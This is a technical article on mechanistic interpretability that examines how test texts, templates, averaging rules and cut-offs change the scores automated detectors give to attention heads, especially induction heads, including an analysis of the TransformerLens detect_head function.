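# How the Choice of Test Text Changes Automated Attention Head Detector Scores

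## Attention heads, head types and the detectors that score them

An attention head detector classifies a language model's attention heads by what they do. It runs the model on a chosen text and gives each head one score for how closely its behaviour matches a template. Researchers use the scores to choose heads for closer study and to compare models. The usual test text is a block of random tokens followed by one or more copies of itself. This is very different from the text used to train language models, so a head's score on it may be a poor guide to what the head does in a news article or a computer program.

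Much of the work concerns the induction head, which continues a sequence by repeating what followed the current token the last time it appeared. It has become a standard example in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain neural networks through their internal computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that field, uses it as a case study in three chapters. The software library TransformerLens includes a detector for it, and published heat maps show induction scores for about 40 models.

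### Where a head reads and what it copies

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token position has a vector of numbers, and each layer updates those vectors. Attention heads are the units that move information from one position to another. Interpretability researchers often use GPT-2 small because it is small and public. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

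At each position (the query position), a head assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one (the key positions). The weights from each query position sum to 1, and the full table of weights is the head's attention pattern. For example, a text might have five tokens: a start marker, "green", "tea", "and", "green". If a head's weights from the second "green" to the five positions are 0.10, 0.05, 0.80, 0.03 and 0.02, in order, the head takes four-fifths of its input at that point from "tea".

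*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes the output of a head at position $i$ as

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the weight from position $i$ to position $j$, $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix of learned numbers. The weights $a_{ij}$ depend on a different learned matrix, $W_{QK}$, which measures how well the vector at $i$ matches the vector at $j$. Researchers call the part of the head that sets the weights the QK circuit (for query and key) and the part that sets the copied content the OV circuit (for output and value).

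Because the two matrices are separate, heads that read from the same place can have opposite effects. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper that introduced the random-token test, describes a few heads in its larger models that matched the reading pattern of an induction head but scored below zero on copying. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar split in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of supplying the missing name at the end of sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some heads attended to "Mary" and raised the probability of that name, while others attended to names in the same way and lowered their probability.

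An attention pattern can be plotted directly, as *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) points out, but the content a head copies is a dense vector whose coordinates need not correspond to anything a person could name. Detectors that score only the pattern are therefore easy to build, but they don't measure what the head copies.

### The main head types

The common head types are named after the position they attend to. At the second "green" in the example, a previous-token head attends to "and", the token just before. A duplicate-token head attends to the first "green", the earlier occurrence of the same token. An induction head attends to "tea", the token that followed the first "green", and raises the probability that "tea" comes next. When nothing in the text triggers a head, it tends to put its weight on the start marker, a pattern called first-token attention or an attention sink.

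Wang and colleagues found previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads active on their IOI sentences. At the second "John", two duplicate-token heads attended to the first "John", and two induction heads attended to the token after the first "John". The two types attend to adjacent positions, so a template that is off by one position will pick out the wrong type.

### Two definitions of an induction head

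Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads in 2021, in two-layer, attention-only models. The mechanism requires two heads. In the example, a previous-token head in the first layer attends from "tea" to "green" and records in the vector at "tea" that "green" came before it. In the second layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "green", with the records at earlier positions, finds the match at "tea", and copies "tea" forward as a prediction. A single head cannot do this because it computes each attention weight from the vectors at two positions, and the vector at "tea" contains no information about the previous token until an earlier head adds it. One-layer models therefore have no induction heads.

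Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour because they wanted to study much larger models, in which such an analysis of the weights becomes far more complicated. They define an induction head as any head that shows two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The first is prefix matching, which means attending to the token that would come next if the sequence repeated. The second is copying, which means raising the logit (the model's raw score for a token, before conversion into a probability) of the token it attends to.

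They used random tokens to rule out a rival explanation. In ordinary text, a head might attend to "tea" after "green" just because tea plausibly follows green, whether or not the two words had already occurred together. In a random sequence, hardly any token is a plausible successor to any other, so a head that still attends to the right place is very likely relying on the repetition. This is a good reason to use the test to isolate induction, but the test doesn't measure how often the same head relies on repetition in real text.

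Variengien, a co-author of the IOI paper, argues in *Some common confusion about induction heads* that people confuse the two definitions and wrongly conclude that researchers have worked out the mechanism of induction heads in large models. A head that implements the two-head circuit will also pass the behavioural test, but a head may pass it in other ways, such as by matching a prefix of several tokens rather than one, or by using positional information instead of a record left by a previous-token head. Variengien finds it overly optimistic to explain a head in layer 28 of a ten-billion-parameter model from its activity on random tokens.

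The two-head account is incomplete even in small models. In a comment published with the Olsson paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that his team replaced the attention of real heads in two-layer models with idealised versions. They measured how much of the increase in loss (the model's prediction error) caused by removing a head was avoided by using the idealised version instead. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the difference for the previous-token head. For the induction head, attention to the first token and to exact one-token matches recovered only about 65%, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%, leaving roughly a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained by these patterns.

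### The four parts of a detector

A detector for any of these types has four parts:

- The probe distribution is the rule that generates or samples the test texts.
- The template specifies, for each query position, which key positions count as a hit.
- The averaging rule fixes the query positions and the number of texts that go into the score.
- The cut-off turns the score into a label.

In symbols, the score of a head $h$ is

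$$S(h) = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \sim D}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{i \in Q(x)}\ \sum_{j \in K(i,x)} a^{h}_{ij}(x)$$

Here $D$ is the probe distribution and $K(i,x)$ is the set of key positions in the template. The averaging rule consists of the two means, over texts $x$ and over query positions $Q(x)$. The head gets the label if $S(h)$ exceeds a cut-off $\tau$. A copying score has the same overall structure but uses a measure of the head's output instead of the attention weight.

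The invented head from the "green tea" example gets very different induction scores depending on these choices, even though the head and the text stay the same. It scores 0.80 when the template is "tea" and the average covers only the second "green". Averaging over all five positions, only one of which has anything to match, lowers the score to 0.16. Moving the template one place to the left, to the first "green", gives a score of 0.05 at the second "green". With a cut-off of 0.5, the head passes only under the first procedure.

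### How Olsson and colleagues measured heads

Olsson and colleagues built three scores and averaged each over 10 examples.

The test text for prefix matching is a block of 25 random tokens, chosen after excluding the most and least common ones. The block appears four times in a row, after a start-of-sequence token. The score is the average attention from each token back to the matching positions in earlier repeats.

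For copying, they again drew 25 random tokens with the same exclusions but did not repeat them. They converted the head's output into its direct effect on every logit, subtracted the mean, and set negative values to zero, which leaves only the logits that the head raises. They then computed the attended token's share of the total rise across the sample's tokens and rescaled it to run from −1 to 1.

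The previous-token score was the average attention from each token to the one before it, measured on an example from the training data rather than on random tokens.

The founding paper tested heads on both natural text and random tokens, and it used the random tokens in two different forms. The choice of text matters here because the paper treats previous-token heads as a building block of induction heads. If heads behave differently on natural and random text, comparing a previous-token score with an induction score mixes differences between the heads with differences between the texts.

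The paper's copying test also departs from its definition of an induction head, which requires both properties on a repeated sequence. The test uses 25 unrepeated tokens, so unless a token recurs by chance, the head has nothing to match and its copying score comes from positions where its trigger is absent. This may matter little if the OV circuit copies whatever token it receives, but the test relies on that assumption.

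Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that they mistakenly left the start token out of the copying test. They add that, without this token, some heads that matched prefixes on real data would get anomalously low scores on the test sequences. Omitting a single token at the front of the text can therefore cause a detector to miss a head.

The averaging rule also affects the scale of the scores. With four copies of the block, a token in the second, third or fourth copy has one, two or three earlier matches, which makes six pairs. Each token has one unit of attention to divide among its matches, so the six pairs share at most three units. Taken literally, the rule averages over every such pair, so the score cannot exceed 0.5, even for a head that attends only to matches. With two copies, the maximum is 1, so a cut-off that suits one of these tests may be far too strict or too lenient for the other.

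Olsson and colleagues set no cut-off themselves. They describe their measurements as a continuum, with a clear subset of heads that show the two properties much more than chance would predict. In small attention-only models, they checked the behavioural scores against measures computed directly from the weights and found good correlations. They had no such check for larger models.

### Which token counts as a match

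Published descriptions of "prefix matching" differ on the key position. In the pattern "A B ... A", some give the earlier A and others give the B that followed it.

Olsson and colleagues are inconsistent about which token an induction head attends to. They define the head as attending to earlier tokens that "were followed by" the current one, then explain this as the token that induction would suggest comes next. In the "green tea" example, the explanation describes "tea", but the definition describes the start marker, since that is the token that "green" followed. The recipe for the score has the same problem, and another passage says an induction head attends to previous instances of the present token, which would be the first "green". A September 2022 correction made the problem worse by removing the phrase "preceded by the current token" as an error, although on a plain reading that phrase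 describes "tea" correctly.

They almost certainly meant B. A head that raises the logit of the token it attends to can predict B only if it attends to B, so the other readings would make the two halves of the definition incompatible. Tom Lieberum, who applied the test to public models and whose comment appears with the paper, also restates it with B as the key position.

Wang and colleagues drew 100 tokens uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary and repeated the sequence, so that each token in the second half has its earlier copy exactly 100 positions back. Their induction score is the average attention to the position 99 places back, which holds the token after the earlier copy. Their duplicate-token score uses the position 100 places back. Different heads ranked near the top on each score. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 (layer 5, head 5, and layer 6, head 9) were among the five highest for induction, and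 heads 3.0 and 0.1 were among the three highest for duplicate tokens.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracks the heads of a two-layer attention-only model through training. The paper attributes its prefix-matching score to Olsson and colleagues but describes it as attention from the second A to the first A. The first A is the key position of a duplicate-token score. Variengien's post describes prefix matching in the same way, even though the author had already corrected one confusion of A and B after a reader's comment.

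The published descriptions compare as follows.

| | Olsson and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Hoogland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text for the induction or prefix-matching score | 25 random tokens, repeated four times, after a start token | 100 random tokens, doubled | 128 tokens with a start token and one planted "A B ... A" |
| Key position as written | Wordings conflict; B is the likely intention | B | Earlier A |
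| Query positions | Tokens with a copy in an earlier repeat | Tokens in the second half | The second A only |
| Cut-off | None; scores form a continuum | Rank among all heads | None stated |
| Text for the previous-token score | Training data | The same doubled random tokens | Random sequences of 16 to 64 tokens, last position only |

It is unclear whether Hoogland and colleagues plotted the score they described. They report that it rises during training for the two second-layer heads that complete the induction circuit, as it should if the template targets B. They also placed a B after the first A, which has no obvious purpose if the score depends only on attention to A. Both facts suggest a mistake in the text rather than in the code. However, these heads may also put some of their attention on the earlier A.

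The same head can therefore get different prefix-matching scores in two papers even if both use the same test text. An experiment on the effect of test text has to keep the template, the averaging rule and the cut-off fixed, and a comparison of published scores has to start from the code that produced them.

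## How the input text enters the score

A head's score depends on both what the head does and how often the test text contains the pattern it responds to. An induction head acts on repeated tokens, which fill about half the positions in a doubled block of random tokens but may fill only one in seven in a short English paragraph. A detector that averages over all positions will give the same head a much higher score on the random text, even if the head follows the same rule on both.

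### Conditional and total scores

In a text with $N$ positions, let $n$ be the number for which the template has at least one target. The opportunity rate is $r = n/N$. Let $a_i$ be the attention that position $i$ gives to its targets, with $a_i = 0$ if it has none.

The conditional score is the mean attention to the targets over the positions where a target exists:

$$C = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} a_i$$

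The total score is the same attention divided by all the attention in the text:

$$T = \frac{\sum_i a_i}{\sum_i \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}}$$

The weights from each position sum to 1, so the denominator of $T$ is just $N$. The numerator is $nC$, from the definition of $C$. Hence

$$T = \frac{n}{N}\, C = r\, C$$

The total score is the opportunity rate times the conditional score. In the "green tea" example, one position in five had a target, so a conditional score of 0.80 gave a total score of 0.16.

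The opportunity rate depends on the text and the template but not on the head. Every position except the first has a previous token, so the rate for a previous-token template is close to 1 unless the text is very short. On a doubled random text, the rate for an induction template is about one half. A perfect previous-token head would therefore get a total score of about 0.99 on that text, and a perfect induction head about 0.50. Using the same cut-off for both types would be about twice as strict for induction heads.

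Opportunity rates on natural text can be much lower. The TransformerLens tutorial *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* prints a short paragraph of technical English split into 66 tokens, including a start token. Only nine positions hold a token that has already appeared, which gives an opportunity rate of 0.14. Longer passages usually have higher rates because they have more earlier tokens to repeat, so total scores from short and long passages are not comparable either.

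The nine repeats are three full stops, an underscore, an asterisk and the words "a", "you", "the" and "this". The last full stop ends the text. At the other eight, the next token is never one that followed an earlier copy, so a head that matched the induction template throughout the paragraph would promote the wrong token every time. On the doubled random text, the same behaviour promotes the right token at every position in the second copy except the last, where the text ends. A model trained on ordinary prose plausibly predicts better by ignoring many of the repeats that the template counts as opportunities for induction.

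### How `detect_head` computes a score

The general-purpose detector in TransformerLens is the function `detect_head`. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026), a report on which lines of the code the library's tests run, contains the full source as of 17 April 2026. The user supplies a model, a text and a template, and the function returns one number for each head.

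The detector first converts the text into tokens, normally with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the front. It accepts text only as a string, so a user who wants to test random tokens has to join them into a string and let the tokenizer split it again, which may not recover the original tokens. For example, if " to" and "ken" are adjacent, they may come back as the single token " token", and the text then has fewer positions than the user intended.

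Next, the function builds the template as a square table with a row for each query position and a column for each key position. It has three built-in templates:

- The previous-token template has a 1 just to the left of the diagonal in every row after the first.
- The duplicate-token template has a 1 wherever an earlier token is identical to the current one.
- The induction template takes the duplicate-token table and moves every 1 one column to the right, from the earlier copy to the token after it.

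For the five tokens BOS, "green", "tea", "and", "green", the duplicate-token template has a single 1, in the last row and the column for the first "green". The induction template has its single 1 in the last row and the column for "tea", so the code uses B as the key position in "A B ... A", in agreement with Wang and colleagues. If a token has several earlier copies, its row has a 1 for each. Users can also pass their own table.

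The function then runs the model and compares each head's attention pattern with the template, using one of two measures. The default, "mul", multiplies the pattern and the template entry by entry, sums the products and divides by the sum of the attention pattern. The result is the total score $T$.

The other measure, "abs", sums the absolute differences between corresponding entries of the two tables, divides by the number of positions and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose a row has $k$ targets and the head gives them total attention $a$. The differences at the targets sum to $k - a$, and those elsewhere sum to $1 - a$. Subtracting both from 1 leaves $2a - k$, so the "abs" score is the mean of $2a_i - k_i$ over all positions.

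With one target per row, "abs" behaves sensibly, giving 1 to a perfect head and −1 to a head that ignores the target. With three targets, even a head that puts all its attention on them gets $2 - 3 = -1$. The documentation gives the range of "abs" as −1 to 1, but a head that ignores a token's five earlier copies gets −5 for that row, and on a repetitive text the whole score can fall below −1. On the 66-token paragraph, a perfect induction head would score 0.14 by "mul" and 0.09 by "abs", because the last full stop has three earlier copies and its row lowers the "abs" score. The problem comes partly from the built-in templates, which place a full 1 on every copy although a head has only one unit of attention to divide among them. A user could avoid this by passing a table whose rows sum to 1, but would then have to predict how the head divides its attention.

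To compute an induction score, the TransformerLens tutorial notebook draws 50 random tokens, repeats them once without adding a start token, and averages the attention from each position to the one 49 places back. This is very nearly a conditional score, so a perfect head gets about 1. `detect_head`, from the same library, would give that head about 0.50 on the same text.

The notebook's score is only nearly conditional because it averages over 51 positions, one more than the second copy contains. The extra position is the last token of the first copy, and the token 49 places before it is the first in the text. Heads often attend to that first token, so a head that never does induction can still score up to 1/51, or about 0.02.

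### One head on three texts

A hypothetical head follows a fixed rule. If the current token has occurred before and is not a common word or punctuation mark, the head gives 0.9 of its attention to the token after the earlier copy and 0.1 to BOS. Otherwise, it gives all its attention to BOS.

The first text is BOS followed by 50 random tokens and an exact copy of them, 101 positions in total. We assume that the 50 tokens are all different, which depends on how they are drawn, and that none is a common word or a punctuation mark. Each of the 50 positions in the second copy has exactly one target, so the opportunity rate is 50/101. A perfect induction head would get the highest possible total score, 0.495. The invented head acts at all 50 positions and gets 0.9 × 50/101, or about 0.45.

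The second text is an invented passage of natural text in which 40% of tokens have occurred before. Three-quarters of those repeats are common words or punctuation, so the head acts on the remaining quarter. The head's total score is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.09.

The notebook's paragraph can serve as a third text. All nine of its repeats are common words or punctuation marks, so the head never acts and scores zero.

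| | Doubled random tokens | Invented natural text | Notebook paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity rate | 0.495 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Share of opportunities on which the head acts | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Conditional score | 0.90 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Total score | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Highest total score any head could get | 0.495 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

With a cut-off of 0.3 on the total score, the head counts as an induction head on the random tokens but not on the other two texts. A researcher who ran only the natural passage would therefore report that the head does something else.

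A cut-off of 0.3 on the total score also corresponds to different conditional scores on different texts, 0.61 on the doubled random tokens and 0.75 on the natural passage. On the notebook paragraph, it would require a conditional score above 2, which is impossible, so a detector with this cut-off would find no induction heads in any model on that text.

Dividing by the opportunity rate removes only a small part of the difference in scores between the two texts. The total score falls by a factor of about 5 from the random tokens to the natural passage. The lower opportunity rate accounts for a factor of about 1.2, and the head's inactivity on common words accounts for a factor of 4. The second factor remains in the conditional score, which falls from 0.90 to 0.225. Conditional scores are better for comparing texts with different amounts of repetition, but they still depend on which tokens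 repeat.

Real heads may differ more than this between texts, because the rules they follow may also change with the text. *Some common confusion about induction heads* raises the possibility that some heads perform induction only when the text has no other pattern they can use, as in a string of random tokens. Such a head would act on even fewer of the repeats in ordinary prose than its behaviour on random tokens suggests.

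### Common words and chance matches

Natural text can also raise the scores of heads that are not matching anything. Suppose the word "the" is at position 300 of a passage and has occurred 15 times before. The induction template then has 15 targets in that row. A head that spread its attention evenly over all 300 positions would place 15/300, or 0.05, on the targets by chance. In the second half of the doubled random text, each row has one target among 52 to 101 positions, so the same head would place only 0.01 to 0.02 on it.

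Heads that attend more to certain kinds of word can score higher. The tokens that follow "the" are mostly nouns and adjectives, so if a head attends to earlier nouns regardless of the current token, many of those nouns will be targets at every "the". This is a version of the rival explanation that led Olsson and colleagues to choose random tokens.

These chance contributions are small compared with a score of 0.45 on random tokens, but they matter when a real effect on natural text is only 0.09. A score from natural text therefore needs either a baseline, such as the score of a head that spreads its attention evenly over the same text, or a selectivity ratio, which compares attention on the targets with attention elsewhere.

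### Excluding the start token

Heads attend to BOS when the text doesn't trigger their function, so a low total score may just mean that the text rarely triggered the head. `detect_head` has options to exclude attention to BOS and attention from each token to itself. Under "mul", the function sets the excluded weights to zero before computing the score, which removes them from the denominator. The score is then the share of the remaining attention that goes to the targets.

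Excluding BOS can make a head that rarely acts look like a clear example of its type. Over a text of 1,000 positions, a head might act just ten times, each time putting 0.9 of its attention on the target and 0.1 on other words. At every other position, it puts all its attention on BOS. The default total score is 9/1,000, or 0.009. With BOS excluded, only ten units of attention remain, so the score is 9/10. That is 100 times higher, and it reflects almost nothing about how rarely the head acts.

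The score is also fragile. If 1% of the same head's attention went to other words at each of the 990 resting positions, the denominator would rise from 10 to 19.9 and the score would fall to 0.45. The head would appear half as pure, even though the change would be barely visible in its attention pattern.

Excluding BOS gives the invented head in the worked example a score of 1 on both the random tokens and the natural passage, because all of its attention outside BOS is on targets. The score no longer shows that the head acts on every repeat in the random tokens but only a quarter of the repeats in the natural passage. On the notebook paragraph, the score is undefined (zero divided by zero) because all of the head's attention is on BOS. Reporting scores with and without BOS would show both how often a head attends to other tokens and how accurately it does so.

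With "abs", excluding BOS removes the differences in the BOS column, so attention on BOS no longer counts as an error. A head that attends only to BOS therefore gets a higher induction score when the text offers fewer opportunities for induction. It scores just over 0.50 on the doubled random tokens, 0.82 on the notebook paragraph, and a perfect 1 on a text with no repeated tokens.

### Options that the code drops

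In the April 2026 code, when a user passes a list of texts with a named template, the function ignores every other option without warning. It calls itself once for each text but passes on only the model, the text and the template. A request for "abs" returns "mul" scores, a request to exclude BOS returns scores that include it, and a request for specific heads returns scores for all of them. For the head that acts ten times in 1,000 positions, a user who asked to exclude BOS would get 0.009 instead of the correct 0.90.

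The function then takes the unweighted mean of the scores, so a text of 20 tokens counts as much as one of 1,000. Short texts tend to have low opportunity rates, so a collection with many of them will have a lower average for that reason alone. Users can weight the texts differently by calling the function on each text separately and averaging the scores themselves.

When a user supplies stored activations from an earlier run, the exclusions under "mul" write zeros into the stored attention patterns. If the user then calls the function again on the same activations with the default settings, the scores will still leave out BOS.

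Whether these faults persist depends on the installed version. The source dates from the day TransformerLens 3.0 came out, and the later documentation page, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.head_detector module*, lists the same options and default but does not show the function body. Larson (2026), the project's lead maintainer, writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the project intends to remove HookedTransformer, the model class that `detect_head` was written for, in the next major version. The TransformerLens migration guide lists the calls that `detect_head` makes to a model as unchanged in the replacement class, so upgrading to version 3 is not in itself a reason to assume the problem is gone. A simple check is to run the same text as a string and as a list of one, with BOS excluded both times, and confirm that the results agree.

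### The induction score in HeadVis

HeadVis, an Anthropic tool for browsing attention heads, computes its induction score on natural text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) define the score as a head's average attention over the pairs of query and key tokens that correspond to literal copying, again with B as the key position. They describe it as the same as the prefix-matching score of Olsson and colleagues, except that it uses a standard dataset instead of repeated random tokens.

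The HeadVis score is closer to a conditional score than to the total score in `detect_head`, because positions with no earlier copy form no pairs and so don't lower the average. But an average over pairs differs from an average over query positions whenever a token has several earlier copies. A word that appears 13 times in a passage has 12 positions with something to match, and these form 1 + 2 + ... + 12 = 78 pairs. The attention from each position sums to 1, so even a perfect head averages only 12/78, or about 0.15, on that word. A name that appears twice forms a single pair, on which a perfect head scores 1. Frequent words form most of the pairs and have the lowest maximum averages, so a head that matches very reliably may still get a modest HeadVis score.

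The definition also leaves open whether B has to appear again after the second A. If B doesn't have to reappear, the notebook paragraph contains 12 pairs, and a perfect head would score 9/12, or 0.75. If B does have to reappear, the paragraph contains no pairs. The stricter reading would keep mostly the repeats where copying gives the right answer, such as names and stock phrases, and discard most of the pairs formed by "the" and the full stop. Luger and colleagues published the interface and a specification for connecting it to a model but left users to write the program that computes the scores, so two groups could reasonably implement the score differently.

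Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced that Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability data, had added public HeadVis scores for more than 36,000 heads from 37 models, with all the data generated from one text collection, pile-uncopyrighted. They found their example, a head in the small 192-head model Qwen 3.5 0.8B, by sorting on the induction score. The head shows the induction pattern on a passage that repeats the species name "Glenea anticepunctata". When a rare name that splits into several tokens recurs, it produces a run of literal matches, much as the second copy of a random block does.

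Using one collection for every model removes a large source of variation, but the test still differs somewhat between models because different model families split text into tokens differently. A name that is one token for one model and four for another provides a different number of matches each time it recurs, so the opportunity rate and the number of pairs can both vary between models given the same text.

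## Choices inside the random-token test

Researchers who test heads on repeated random tokens choose which tokens to draw, how long to make the block, how many copies to use, and what to put before and between the copies, and their choices differ. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) draws 50 tokens uniformly from the vocabulary, puts BOS in front, repeats the block once and averages over 40 sequences. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses four copies of a 50-token block and five draws. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) repeats a uniformly drawn block and computes its scores with TransformerLens. Few researchers have changed one of these settings while keeping the others fixed, so some of the evidence about them is indirect.

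### Which tokens to draw

A uniform draw from the vocabulary is as likely to pick a rare word fragment as "the". Some of the tokens it can pick, which researchers call undertrained tokens, hardly ever occurred in the model's training data. If the model never learned a useful vector for a token, a head may fail to match two copies of it for reasons unrelated to induction.

Olsson and colleagues left out the most and least common tokens to avoid this problem. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) instead shuffle the tokens of a document from the Pile, a public collection of training text. This keeps natural token frequencies, so common tokens can occur several times in one block, adding matches that a block of 50 different tokens would not contain.

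Penzai's *Induction Heads in Gemma 2B* (2024), a tutorial for an interpretability library, uses 20 random digits after BOS, repeated once, instead of drawing from the general vocabulary. It reports that Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, tends to handle uniformly drawn token IDs poorly, but it gives no scores for them. With the digits, the model's accuracy was 5–10% on the first copy and rose to 80–100% after the first four digits of the second.

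Digits are familiar to the model, but there are only ten of them. In the tutorial's string, the digit 3 occurs once and the other digits used occur two or three times each. Three digits in a row always identify a unique place in the block, but one or two often don't. The slow rise in accuracy may therefore reflect this ambiguity rather than weak induction heads.

This ambiguity can also change a head's score. A hypothetical head might divide its attention evenly among the tokens that followed all earlier copies of the current token. On a doubled block of 20 different tokens, this head scores 1 with a template for attention 19 places back. On the tutorial's digits, it scores about 0.33 with the same template, because most of its attention goes to the tokens that followed other copies of the digit.

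Among ordinary words, frequency seems to matter mainly for very small models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested copying in five models from the public Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each text had five words, a target word, ten other words and the first five words again, and the model then had to predict the target. All the words in a text came from the same frequency band, and the researchers matched word lengths across bands. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 30.1% on the lowest-frequency of the four main bands to 67.0% on the highest-frequency one. The larger models reached at least 92.9% on every band.

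Makou and colleagues also searched each model for the connections that the task depends on, using the four bands and a control set weighted by word frequency. Of the connections that make up the previous-token and induction mechanism, 85–100% appeared in all five conditions. The connections found in only one condition were mostly unstable when the researchers repeated the search. These connections also improved copying on the other bands almost as much as on their own band.

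These results suggest that moderate differences in word frequency should not greatly change which heads a detector finds in a larger model, but the researchers measured accuracy and connections rather than induction scores. They also used only whole lowercase words and left the rarest band out of the main analysis because only 97 words qualified. They did not test word fragments, unusual scripts or undertrained tokens, all of which a uniform draw includes.

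### Text, speech and mixed tokens

*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) changed the kind of token and kept the rest of the test the same. It studied SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B trained further on text mixed with speech. The model receives speech as tokens that each represent 25 milliseconds of audio.

Each test sequence contained four copies of a block of 50 different tokens, excluding the most and least frequent 4% of the vocabulary. The researchers averaged over 25 such sequences, whereas earlier work had used five. They ran the test with text tokens only, with speech tokens only, and with 25 of each in a random order. Similar heads scored highly in all three versions, but their scores varied. Llama-2-7B generally scored higher than SpiritLM. The researchers suggest that SpiritLM's additional training on speech may have weakened induction,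 but they say this needs checking.

They also scored SpiritLM's heads on 120 real prompts that asked it to turn written sentences into speech. For each token with an earlier copy, they measured attention to the token that followed that copy, scoring text and speech separately. The distribution of scores across heads again looked similar to the one from random tokens, but only 25 heads were among the 50 highest-scoring for both kinds of token.

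SpiritLM has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 50 would share two or three on average. An overlap of 25 is therefore strong evidence that many heads work on both kinds of token. But a researcher who tested only text tokens would miss half of the top speech heads. Removing the 25 heads found only on the speech list reduced performance about as much as removing all 50, so the missed heads mattered for the task. Pouw and colleagues give no overlap figures for the random sequences, so the top heads there could differ just as much even though the distributions look similar.

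### How long a match precedes the target

The prefix is the run of tokens that comes just before the target and also appeared earlier in the text. In "A B ... A", where B is the target, the prefix is one token long. In "A B C ... A B", where C is the target, it is two tokens long.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that two induction heads in GPT-2 small, 5.1 and 5.5, respond very differently to prefix length. They had trained sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's output into many simpler features, and noticed that the main features of head 5.1 responded to matches of at least two tokens. They then tested both heads on random tokens with prefixes of different lengths. Head 5.1's induction score was below 0.3 on short prefixes and rose sharply to over 0.7 once the prefix reached two tokens. Head 5.5 already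 scored 0.7 on short prefixes, and its score rose only slightly on longer ones.

The usual test hides this difference because almost all of its prefixes are longer than one token. In a doubled block of 50 different tokens, the match is one token long at the start of the second copy and grows by one token at each later position, so 49 of the 50 query positions have a prefix of at least two. If head 5.1 scored 0.3 at the first position and 0.7 at all the others, its average would be 0.69, almost the same as head 5.5's.

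A test with a single planted "A B ... A", like the one Hoogland and colleagues describe, has a prefix of one token. With B as the key position, head 5.1 would score 0.3 or less and head 5.5 about 0.7. At a cut-off of 0.5, both heads would pass the doubled-block test, but only head 5.5 would pass the planted test.

Kissane and colleagues checked this difference on real text. They took passages from the training distribution in which at least two tokens matched and replaced one of them with a random token, so that only the token just before the target still matched. The average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05 for head 5.1 but was still 0.43 for head 5.5. Head 5.1 therefore needs the longer match in real text too. In the technical paragraph from the TransformerLens tutorial, none of the nine repeats continues an earlier match, so every prefix is one token long and head 5.1 should barely respond.

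Other models may not divide the work between heads in this way. Kissane and colleagues cite work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who studied two induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model and found that both showed the long-prefix behaviour.

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, tested how match length affects attention in Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. The study measured lift, the attention a token receives divided by the head's average attention at the same distance, so a lift of 1 means no preference. Averaged over all 1,024 heads, weighted by how much attention each contributed, lift was 1.71 for tokens that followed a one-token match, 3.80 after a two-token match and 4.6 after a match of three or more tokens.

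The pattern also held for most individual heads that responded strongly to repetition. Of 107 heads with a lift of at least 3 on one-token matches, 101 had a lift at least 1.5 times as high with longer matches, five stayed flat and one fell. Much of the increase came between one and two tokens, as in GPT-2 small. For example, one head in layer 18 had a lift of 20.7 after one matching token, 176.3 after two and 147.0 after three or more.

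The novels provide good evidence that sensitivity to prefix length is common, but not that it works the same way in every head. Longer matches in prose are often names or stock phrases, so their content may account for some of the extra attention. The group of 107 also includes only heads that respond to a single matching token, so it leaves out any head that responds only to longer matches.

### How many earlier copies compete

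When a block of distinct tokens repeats only once, each token in the second copy has one earlier match. A head that always reads from the latest match therefore gets the same score as one that always reads from the first, or one that divides its attention among all matches.

In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) found all three behaviours in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B by giving it a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* repeated seven times. In layer 15, head 1 attended most to the latest copy, head 6 attended most to the first, and head 4 spread its attention roughly evenly over all the copies. Head 7 also spread its attention over the copies but included the tokens around each target. The heads may behave differently on random tokens, since this test used a natural phrase.

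Using more copies reveals these preferences only if the score keeps the copies separate. For example, three hypothetical heads might put all their attention on correct matches in a text with four copies of a block. One always attends to the latest copy, one always attends to the first, and one divides its attention equally. Their scores, averaged over the second, third and fourth copies, are as follows.

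| Scoring rule | Latest copy | First copy | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the attention on all earlier matches | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over all matching pairs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Count only the match one block back | 1 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

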